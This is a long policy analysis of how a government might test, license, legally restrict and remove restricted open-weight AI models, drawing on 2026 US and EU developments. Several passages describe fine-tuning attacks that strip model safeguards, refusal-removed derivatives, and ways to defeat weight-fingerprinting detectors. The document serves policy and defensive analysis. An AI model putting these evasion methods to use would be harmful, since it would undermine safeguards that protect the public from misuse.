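The test was demanding in one respect, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. But OpenAI had a commercial interest in the outcome, and it defined High capability, ran the tests and made the decision itself. A regulator would have to take over at least the definition and the decision. It would also have to limit the use of comparisons with other open-weight models to justify approvals. Otherwise, a series of approvals could add up to an increase in risk that nobody would have approved in one step.

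### The limits of a passed test

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do it, but a model that fails may still be able to, because the testers' methods may not have brought the ability out.

Part of the problem is that testers may make too few attempts to see a rare success. Suppose an altered model succeeds at an attack in 1 per cent of attempts. Testers who run it 100 times have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who runs it 500 times has a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one. Those 500 attempts would cost $23,000 at $46 each, AISI's estimate for one long run with GLM-5.2. Real targets may notice repeated failures and respond, so this calculation applies better to practice systems and undefended networks than to a well-guarded bank.

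Extra test runs would reduce this uncertainty, but only for the methods the testers tried. Someone may later find better training data or connect the model to a tool that did not exist during testing, and the developer cannot recall weights it has already released.

A regulator can leave a safety margin by refusing models that score somewhat below the danger line. The margin can be modest if the goal is to keep a dangerous capability from attackers for the next six months, because testers need only anticipate the methods attackers might find in that time. Lasting protection would require testers to anticipate everything anyone might do with the weights in later years. A margin wide enough for that would keep many useful and probably harmless models off the market.

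### Refusing, delaying or changing a release

If a model fails testing, the regulator can refuse publication outright. The developer may still be able to offer the model through an API, so refusal need not waste the money spent on training. A refusal with no end date is meant as lasting denial, but by the weakest-link rule it accomplishes little once a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model.

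Delay is easier to justify in most cyber cases. The regulator could set a release date or tie release to an event, such as software companies patching the flaws the model found. A fixed date is more predictable for the developer, but tying release to an event protects defenders if they fall behind schedule. The delay could also end when a comparable open-weight model appears elsewhere.

Releasing a model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, makes better use of the waiting time because a regulator could look at what happens at each stage before allowing the next. Misuse through the API would be a warning, but an absence of misuse there would be weaker evidence about the risk of releasing the weights, because the API's safeguards are still in place.

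Developers can also filter hazardous text out of the training data, but if a regulator finds a problem in a finished model, filtering is an option only if the developer is willing to retrain much of it. This is a reason for regulators to involve developers early.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of such text to see whether the knowledge would come back. Filtering held up at least ten times better than safeguards added later, the advantage described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

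That is a real improvement, but the attack took little computing. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, it took about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or roughly nine hours on one high-end chip. Collecting over 200 million words of suitable text would take much more effort. Filtering may therefore stop opportunists but not a well-staffed laboratory. A model with a search tool can also look up what the filter removed. Filtering looks less promising for cybersecurity, because much of what a model needs for hacking is ordinary knowledge of programming and networks.

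Tamper-resistant training tries to protect a finished model's safeguards from being removed by fine-tuning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulated fine-tuning attacks during training, adjusted the weights to make those attacks fail, and reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran attacks on this method and one other with small changes, such as shuffling the training examples differently, and some of the protection collapsed. A regulator should be wary of accepting such safeguards as a condition of release unless independent attackers have tried hard to break them.

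### The US review system of 2026

The United States has built part of such a system without requiring anyone to use it. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), directing a group of agencies to develop, within 60 days, a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model".

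The order therefore covers models based on their tested capability and sets no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government systems, decides which models the order covers. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian regulator. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their models to the test, but it also makes it hard for them to predict whether the order will cover a model, and for outsiders to tell whether the NSA set the cutoff correctly. The order sets up no similar test for biology, where the argument for restriction is strongest.

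Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order sets no timetable for public release, although some descriptions treat the 30 days as the period before it. The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, so the system resembles the first stages of a staged release. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for publishing or distributing models.

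The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August, when the White House met the leading AI companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

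Trump's AI framework largely excludes open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies can submit closed models for review, and that the text disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. The more serious gap is that the framework offers no pre-release review of models that developers intend to publish.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further set of promises at the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while others call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for companies to monitor what their models can do during training and deployment, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'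 Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), an internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should check them again, and a committee of independent board members should oversee both.

The signatories don't have to show anyone their weights before publishing them, and the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement morally binding. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed but called it only "a start". The outside audits could still help a later permission system, since they would give a group of people experience in checking frontier developers.

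### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank, which often opposes the administration, cites events in the weeks after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. A company that saw this happen to a competitor may reasonably doubt that it is free to refuse.

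The order's wording supports the opposite view, since a developer can stay out of the framework without breaking any of its rules. OpenAI, too, acted on a request. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing and warns that major developers could decline to take part. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing regime.

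The critics have the stronger argument about the largest American developers of closed models. These companies have strong reason to comply with a government request when the government has just forced a competitor to withdraw its products, and OpenAI waited 12 days for approval. Yet they get few of the protections that normally come with a licence, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. Open-weight models are different, because nobody has to ask before publishing them. A mandatory system for those models would need a legal basis and far more testing than the government does now.

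### Staff and computing power for mandatory tests

The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on existing funds and leaves it unclear what resources the benchmarking will get. For a mandatory system, a rough estimate is that each full test would take about 1.1 years of one person's work. This assumes that a test occupies 12 specialists for four weeks, which fits the 30-day window, and that a year has 44 working weeks. The specialists would include hackers, biologists and people who can fine-tune very large models.

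If the threshold follows the frontier, the agency would need 16 testers for the roughly 15 models a year that Kumar and Manning forecast. It would need about 73 under a fixed threshold of 10^25, assuming that 200 models exceed the threshold by the end of 2028, which is near the middle of their forecast range, and that a third of those appear in 2028. Managers, security staff, lawyers and people to update the tests might double both figures, to roughly 30 and 150. McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude models, so the forecast could be too high.

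The agency would need more testers than its average workload requires, because developers often release models at about the same time. Four submissions in one month would occupy 48 testers, three times as many as 15 evenly spaced models would require. The agency could borrow staff or let some developers wait, but a long queue would delay releases without anyone having decided to delay them.

The computing for each test would cost about half a million dollars, assuming it uses 512 chips for two weeks at $3 per chip per hour. That comes to about $8 million a year for 15 models and $35 million for 67. Developers could pay this through a fee, since it is small compared with the cost of developing a leading model. Recruiting staff would be harder, because the agency would compete with the companies it regulates for the same few people.

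Biology testing may not fit into 30 days. Written questions are quick, but in the most informative experiments, novices carry out laboratory work with and without a model's help, which can take months. A regulator could use the quick tests to decide which models should wait for the slow ones. If it wanted to keep denying access over the long term, it would also have to retest cleared models whenever attackers found better methods. If a model's weights were already public, a worse result would come too late to prevent access.

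## Finding the legal power to stop publication

Even if a regulator concludes that a model is too dangerous to publish, the developer can publish it unless a law forbids it. No US statute clearly does, so an administration that wanted to act without Congress would have to rely on a law written for another purpose. The candidates are export controls, emergency economic powers, the power over foreign information technology, and the Defense Production Act.

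### Export controls and published files

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most US export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can require a licence before a company sends certain software or technology abroad, or releases technology to a foreign national in the US. Handing over unpublished model weights probably counts as releasing technology, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 Harvard Law Review essay.

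The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the online text of the rule as of August 2026, excludes unclassified software and technology from the export regulations once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough. The upload itself also seems not to need a licence. In older guidance, the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, BIS explained that the regulations do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". A scientist could therefore send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal without asking permission.

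Because of this exclusion, an American developer might need a licence to give its weights to three foreign security firms under a promise of secrecy, but would not need one to release them to the whole world. In this respect, a staged release carries more legal risk than immediate publication, even though it is safer.

BIS could try to close the gap, because the exclusion is part of its own regulations and it has already made exceptions. Some published encryption software is still controlled, as are files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame. BIS could add a similar exception for the weights of models with specified capabilities. Because BIS can change the wording of the rule, *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is too pessimistic on that point when it calls the gap "effectively unsolvable". It is less certain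 that a court would uphold the new exception.

An export rule would also be poorly suited to preventing misuse. It would aim to keep models from foreigners, so a developer could still offer downloads to people who proved they were American. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that such checks would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse, and that people abroad could evade them through theft or intermediaries. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is more hopeful, but only about controls applied at the right chokepoints.

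BIS can act quickly against a single company by telling it in a confidential letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export, as it did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. The legal question in that case was whether remote use of a model is an export. If BIS instead sent a letter about a planned upload, the weights would be subject to the regulations when the letter arrived, but the developer could argue that uploading them would publish them and so remove them from the regulations' scope. No court has settled this question.

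### How the AI Diffusion Rule treated weights

The government's most ambitious attempt to control weights was the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). For models above the rule's compute threshold, BIS would normally refuse a licence to send unpublished weights abroad, except to 18 favoured partners such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. The rule also applied to closed models that foreign companies trained on chips subject to US rules. BIS reasoned that one diverted copy could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model.

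BIS exempted weights that anyone can download, although the same reasoning would seem to apply even more strongly to them. It explained that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that it judged the best open-weight models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought that "for now" the benefits of publication to small research groups and companies, among others, outweighed the risks. BIS promised to keep watching the risks, as NTIA had advised in 2024.

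The exemption covered all published weights, however powerful the model. A company that could not get a licence to send its weights to a data centre in Brazil could lawfully have posted them online for everyone. People could also modify a published model without making it subject to the controls, as long as they used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total training compute, whichever was higher.

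The rule also dropped the controls on any closed model less capable than the best open-weight model, because BIS saw no point in guarding weights when anyone could download better ones. Each stronger open-weight release, from any country, would therefore have removed the controls on more closed models. This approach suits a policy of delaying access to a given capability, but it could not have denied access permanently.

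Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. The Harvard Law Review essay recounts that on 13 May the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". The essay adds that the classification BIS had created for model weights disappeared with the rule, so BIS had no ready-made category to use against Anthropic a year later. An agency writing a new rule today could not simply copy the old judgement about published models, because in January 2025 no model, open or closed, could do what GLM-5.3 did in the simulated attacks of autumn 2026.

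### Emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block dealings with foreign countries and nationals after declaring an emergency. It goes further than export law in some ways, and the Treasury has used it, for example, to bar companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia. But a provision called the Berman Amendment forbids the president to use the act against "informational materials", a limit the export statute doesn't have.

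Whether a file of weights counts as informational material is unsettled. Harvard Law Review considers it plausible that Anthropic's Fable model and its outputs qualify, and a company suing over the June order has already made the argument in court. The argument seems stronger for a published file than for a hosted model, because the public receives the file itself. The act is also of little use against an American developer that publishes to Americans, because its powers depend on some foreign interest.

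The same act underlies Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information technology. Officials can use the order against technology imported from those adversaries, so it might help restrict a Chinese model that American companies want to adopt. It is a weak basis for stopping an American company from releasing its own model, because it concerns imports.

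The Defense Production Act has a different limitation, which is that Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence. It lets the president put government orders ahead of private contracts, allocate materials and services, punish the hoarding of scarce materials, and compel companies to supply information. President Biden relied on it for parts of his 2023 order on AI, and nobody challenged that order in court before President Trump revoked it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how US courts might treat AI restrictions, see some room for using the act. A generous reading might let the government make cloud companies put vetted customers first, or report large training runs. But a file that anyone can copy is hardly a scarce material. The power to collect information could still give a regulator the figures on training compute that companies now keep secret,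 though it would not let the regulator stop a release.

Two Supreme Court decisions make it riskier to stretch any of these laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which concerned a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal, the court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Mark and Scher have no doubt that a licensing system for AI would raise a major question, and they conclude that Congress must act. The government would probably answer that courts give the president more discretion in national security. That argument might save a short emergency order, but it is a weak basis for a permanent system.

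### The encryption cases

Even a clear statute could fail in court if it conflicted with the US First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts have considered before whether that protection covers software. The closest precedent comes from the 1990s, when the government kept strong encryption software on the Munitions List and required a licence to export it.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the version that programmers write and read, along with a paper explaining the method. He sued, arguing that the licensing rules kept him from teaching his own work, presenting it at conferences or posting it in online discussions. In 1996 a federal trial court agreed that his code was speech and that the rules unlawfully restrained it. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also sided with him in 1999,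 but it did not extend the protection to object code, the machine-readable version that a computer runs.

The case never produced a final answer. The government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, before a larger panel of the appeals court could rehear the case, and the Supreme Court never took it up. The government gave up most of the control without conceding that it lacked the power. Under the current eCFR text, published encryption software is still subject to export control unless it meets certain conditions.

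In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another encryption case, the Sixth Circuit took a middle position, ruling that source code is protected speech but that judges should also consider what the code can do. Courts have since allowed the government to prosecute an engineer for exporting nuclear reactor simulation software, to require sellers of trading-advice software to register, and to restrict files for 3D-printed guns. Mark and Scher point out that the judges disagreed about whether the software was speech, but in each case accepted the government's reasons for regulating what the software did.

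### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights resemble object code more than source code. People use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly instruct a machine. Mark and Scher agree, since engineers discuss training methods but not a trillion individual weights. They therefore expect courts to protect training algorithms, which people write and read, but probably not the resulting weights. On this view, a law against publishing weights is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than one that also covers research papers and training code.

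Opponents argue from the purpose of model weights. An essay in Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that language models are models of expression and so have a clear claim to be treated as "pure speech". In *AI + 1A*, Bartholdi (2026) concentrates on the outputs. He argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and decide what a model will refuse to do. His argument would make it harder to require filtered training data or particular refusals. It less clearly gives anyone a right to the weights, because a person can receive a model's answers through an API.

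Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position in between. A chatbot's answers are hard to see as one person speaking to another, because it may say that Paul is the best Beatle when everyone at the company that made it disagrees. But the essay still leaves weights some First Amendment protection. A law that banned only models critical of the government, for example, would surely be unconstitutional even if the weights themselves were not speech.

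The comparison with object code seems the better argument, at least for a law that targets what a model can do. But no Supreme Court ruling settles the question, and people are looking for cases that might. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who wanted lawyers to find the best facts for showing that making, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression.

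Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, while Mark and Scher think weights are probably unprotected. Their practical advice is much the same. Vagle wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections regardless, and Mark and Scher tell lawmakers to assume a high level of protection so that the system survives if courts do protect weights.

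### Licensing as a prior restraint

If weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint: it stops expression in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts are especially hostile to outright bans of this kind. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the standard associated with that case, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

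The US government has met the legal standard for blocking publication at least once. In 1979 a trial court stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject. The injunction was useful only until someone else published, and restrictions on AI models have the same weakest-link problem.

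Permit requirements are easier to defend in court than bans. Cities license parades, and some once licensed films. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat case-by-case approval of models like these licenses, provided that the law has four safeguards: clear standards for approval, a prompt decision by the agency, the developer's right to go to court, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. A general moratorium on releases would be harder to defend because it is closer to a ban.

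The voluntary system of 2026 would fail several of these tests if Congress made it mandatory without changing it. The NSA's secret cutoff gives developers no clear standard to meet, and no court reviews the agency's decisions. A court may also find that a decision that takes months of biology experiments is not prompt.

A judge would also ask whether the law targets particular content. If it regulates only what software does, the government must show that the law is substantially related to an important interest. If it targets content, it faces strict scrutiny and must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This distinction is hard to draw for AI. Testing whether a model can break into a network looks like testing conduct, but testing whether it will explain how to culture a pathogen measures the text it produces. Mark and Scher therefore expect that biological safeguards may face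 strict scrutiny.

They think a law could still survive. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity to train two designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. This helps the case for acting before a disaster, but the comparison is weak in one respect, because the charity wanted to help two named groups, while a developer that publishes weights gives them to everyone, and most of those people are harmless.

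The availability of foreign models could also affect whether a restriction is narrowly tailored. A restriction fails that test if it covers too much, but it may also fail if it covers too little to serve its purpose. A developer could argue that refusing permission to publish achieves little when an equally capable Chinese model is free to download. The government could easily answer that argument for a six-month hold that begins before any equivalent exists. A refusal meant to last for years would become harder to justify with each foreign release.

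### The European approach

The European Union does not require anyone to get permission before publishing a model. Its AI Act regulates companies that put models on the European market, but partly exempts open models. If the licence lets people freely use, change and share a model, and the weights and basic information about it are public, the developer does not have to prepare the usual technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

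The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Their developers must notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. An American developer of a comparable open-weight model has no such federal duties.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a systemic risk. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

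These powers are broad, but most of them would come too late to keep published weights from spreading. The Commission would have its best chance when a developer releases a model in stages, because it could examine the hosted version and order restrictions before the weights were published. The risk of a large fine may also make a company careful before release, though a foreign laboratory with no European business has much less reason to worry about one.

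### What a US statute would have to contain

Congress would first have to explicitly authorize a named agency to forbid the publication of certain model weights. The law should cover publication to Americans as well as foreigners, which an export control does not do well, and it should override the exclusion in section 734.7 for those models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that Congress should make risk review mandatory and expressly include open-weight models. The statute should exempt research papers and training code because they are better-protected kinds of speech.

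The standards need to be public and specific. A statute could name the dangers and have the agency publish the scores that count as failure while keeping the most hazardous test questions secret. Mark and Scher suggest basing the tests on the risk frameworks that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already use, which would help the government show that the law is narrow.

The agency must also be able to update its tests quickly. A major federal rule can spend eight months in review and public comment (90 days in White House review, 60 days in public comment and 90 days in a second review), not counting the time it takes to write. That is longer than the four to seven months by which open-weight models trailed closed ones in AISI's July cyber tests. Congress could exempt technical updates from parts of this process, as Mark and Scher recommend. The exemption should go no further, because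 developers could fairly complain that standards that change without notice are unclear.

Deadlines would protect both the developer and the government. The agency might have 30 days from receiving a model to approve it or go to court, and if it did neither, the developer could publish. If the quick tests suggested a biological danger, the agency could ask a judge for more time to finish laboratory experiments. The government would have to prove its case, and the judge could examine classified evidence in private. The developer could not publish during the review, so the statute should set penalties large enough to deter a company that expects to profit from publishing before the review ends.

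Finally, the law should make every refusal expire, perhaps after six months for a cyber capability. The agency could extend a refusal only by proving again that it served a purpose. In the meantime, vetted researchers could work with the weights, an arrangement Just Security favours for high-risk models.

A government that wanted to deny access long term would have to win those extensions repeatedly, probably with weaker evidence each time. It would also need powers over people other than developers, since a ban on publishing does not make possessing a copy a crime.

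## Keeping restricted weights off hosting sites

Copies of a banned model can still spread. A developer may ignore the ban, someone may steal the weights, or a partner who received them legally may pass them on. The government then has to find the copies, get hosts to remove them and stop companies from selling access to the model.

Meta tried to contain leaked weights in 2023. In late February it offered the weights of its first Llama models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people downloading a file also pass pieces of it to each other, so Meta had no central copy to remove. GitHub took down a tool for downloading the weights after receiving a copyright notice, but by then a programmer had shown a compressed version running on a laptop. That July Meta published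 the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

### Who can remove a copy

*Economies of Open Intelligence* describes Hugging Face as the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. Hugging Face's *2024 NTIA Response* describes the company as based in the United States and France, so both governments can give it orders. Nvidia was buying it for $12.9 billion in August 2026, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？*. Nvidia needs US export licences for some of its chip sales, so its ownership would probably make Hugging Face more responsive to the US government.

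Other companies see less of what is in a file but can still get in the way of people looking for it.

| Point of control | What it can see | What it can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repository, such as Hugging Face or ModelScope | The file, the uploader's account, download counts | Scan, hold or delete the file; suspend the account | Copies people already have |
| Cloud company | Billing details, rented chips, data traffic | Drop a model from its catalogue; cut off a customer | Usually, what is in a customer's private storage |
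| Code host, such as GitHub | Scripts, links, small files | Delete download tools and instructions | Weights stored elsewhere |
| Search engine | Public pages that offer the file | Leave those pages out of its results | Links in private chats |
| Network operator | Addresses users connect to, amount of data | Block a site's address | Encrypted content; users who route round the block |

BitTorrent is easier to monitor in one respect, because anyone who joins a download can see the internet addresses of the other participants. Investigators could use those addresses to find people who are sharing a banned model, but not people who downloaded it earlier and have since gone offline.

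American law generally shields websites from civil suits over what their users upload, so Congress would have to create a duty to remove weights. It could borrow from laws on other material. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent, and requires them to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. A 2021 EU regulation gives hosts one hour after an official order to remove terrorist content. A rule for weights could make a host liable if it ignored an official notice or skipped a required scan. Liability for every copy, including those the host could not have recognised, would encourage it to delete any model whose origin was unclear. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) discusses a reported US plan to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

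Even a one-hour deadline for deleting a banned model could be too long. Suppose each person who downloads the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of posting it somewhere else. If the host deletes the file after 50 downloads, there is a 95 per cent chance that nobody reposts it. After 5,000 downloads, that chance is below 1 per cent. A host would therefore do better to check large uploads before publishing them than to publish them first and delete the banned ones quickly.

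### Matching exact copies

The simplest check compares file hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files practically never do. A regulator could send hosts a list of hashes without sending them the weights, and a host could check each upload against the list almost instantly.

But if someone changes one weight out of billions, the hash is completely different. Ordinary users defeat this check unintentionally when they compress models by storing each weight less precisely, merge several models by averaging their weights, or fine-tune a model for their own work. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page showed 1.38 million downloads for a compressed version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made by another group, and 117,000 for DeepSeek's own upload. A hash of the original would not have matched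 the version that most people were downloading. Four of the 30 models then trending on the page had names indicating that someone had removed their refusals.

Hugging Face listed 3,192,960 models at that time, but nobody has a reliable count of how many are derivatives of others. For Alibaba's Qwen family alone, Hugging Face's autumn report counted more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). The site's summer report, which Constellation Research quotes, counted 151,448 and said that users were adding roughly 180 to 210 a day. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August, Fortune (2026) reported. The counts may differ partly because uploaders don't have to say which model they started from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research that found no documented parent for over 60 per cent of the models on the site.

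### Matching altered copies

To find derivatives, a host has to compare the models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, so a derivative stays much closer to its parent than to an independently trained model. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples weights at the same positions in two models and compares them in four ways. One method treats the samples as two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates *a·b* / (|*a*| |*b*|). The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and near 0 if they are unrelated. A heavily compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

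For a model with 7 billion weights, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes. The stored fingerprint is about 1.5 megabytes and does not contain the full weights, so a regulator could give it to hosts as it would a hash.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 models whose origins the developers had documented, but excluded two that it was not built to assess. It identified the correct parent for all of the other 13 and gave no false positives in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. Because the test was small, the true detection rate could still be as low as 79 per cent, and the true false positive rate as high as 2.8 per cent. At that false positive rate, scanning every model on Hugging Face for a single banned model would wrongly flag almost 90,000 models.

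Checking only new uploads is much more manageable. The site grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million models in the first seven months of 2026, or about 2,500 a day, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026). If each check takes two minutes, four ordinary computers could keep up, although very large models would take longer. Even the worst false-positive rate consistent with the test would produce about 70 wrong matches a day, which a small team could review. *AttnDiff* (2026), another fingerprinting paper, recommends this kind of human review because a wrong match could lead to legal accusations against a legitimate developer.

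A regulator would also have to decide how closely a model must resemble a banned one to be banned too. If it bans one version of a model but permits an earlier one, a fine-tuned model may resemble both so closely that the tool reports a tie, as can happen with two versions of Mistral-7B. Merged models raise a similar question. The tool recovered the proportions of one three-way merge to within about one percentage point, but it needed a list of possible parents. The proportions also don't show whether the dangerous ability survived, so a merged model that is 20 per cent derived from a banned one might have to be tested again.

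People who want to hide a model can rearrange its weights in ways that leave its behaviour unchanged, which defeats three of the tool's four comparisons. They can also add or remove layers, as the developer of a model called SOLAR did without trying to hide anything, and the tool then finds no match. Because the tool is public, they can keep changing the model until the tool no longer detects it. They could also avoid model repositories and put an encrypted archive on a general file-sharing site, where the host would see only meaningless data.

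Newer methods are harder to fool in some respects. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that heavy fine-tuning weakened two weight-based methods, while its own method gave similarity scores close to 1 for every fine-tuned model. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the internal patterns linked to refusing harmful requests. In tests on 76 derivatives of seven models, its method worked best on compressed copies and less well on merges, and it had more trouble with distilled models and with pruned models, which have had parts removed. It might also struggle with the altered models that matter most for misuse, because their makers deliberately remove the refusals.

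A cloud company's customer could also sell access to a banned model under a new name. An investigator without the weights can only send requests to the service and study the answers. *TokenPrint* (2026) reports that such answers can show that two models are related but cannot reliably establish a model's exact origin. The answers might justify a closer look, but the regulator would then need the power to make the cloud company or its customer produce the weights.

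### Whether removal achieves anything

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued in Tech Policy Press in August 2026 that a ban could work. He says people would have to get a banned model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of them. He thinks a ban would drive the model underground and make it as unattractive to ordinary companies as other goods on the dark web. He also quotes Tony Peng, an AI reporter who disagrees, saying that weights are "shared globally in minutes" and that a US ban would stop only legitimate American users. Schiffer (2026) also considers open-weight models far harder to contain than physical supply chains in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*.

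MacCarthy overstates how much people depend on the big platforms, since BitTorrent needs no central host and some groups own enough chips. But Peng's "minutes" depends on the size of the model and the speed of the connection. Sending one copy of Kimi K3 over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second would take a week. A model with 27 billion weights, compressed to four bits each, would take an hour and a half on the same connection, or two minutes on a one-gigabit line.

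Download figures support MacCarthy's claim about ordinary users. According to 华尔街见闻, 1.5 per cent of the models on Hugging Face account for 99.2 per cent of downloads, so most people take what is popular and easy to find. Among models of known size, those with more than 100 billion weights account for only 1 per cent of all-time downloads, which suggests that fewer private copies of them exist.

MacCarthy compares a ban on dangerous models with the bans on guns, copyright infringement and child abuse imagery. He gives no figures, but figures from similar efforts support him on some points and Peng on others.

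Removal has worked best against child sexual abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for them, says that the share of known material hosted in the UK fell from 18 per cent in 1996 to less than 1 per cent by 2003. Hosts exchange lists of image fingerprints, some of which still match a resized picture. But clearing most of the material from British hosts did not end the supply, and in 2024 the foundation confirmed 291,273 webpages containing it, nearly all on servers abroad. The ban on these images also has advantages that a ban on weights would lack, since possession is a crime in most countries and almost nobody has a legitimate reason to keep a copy.

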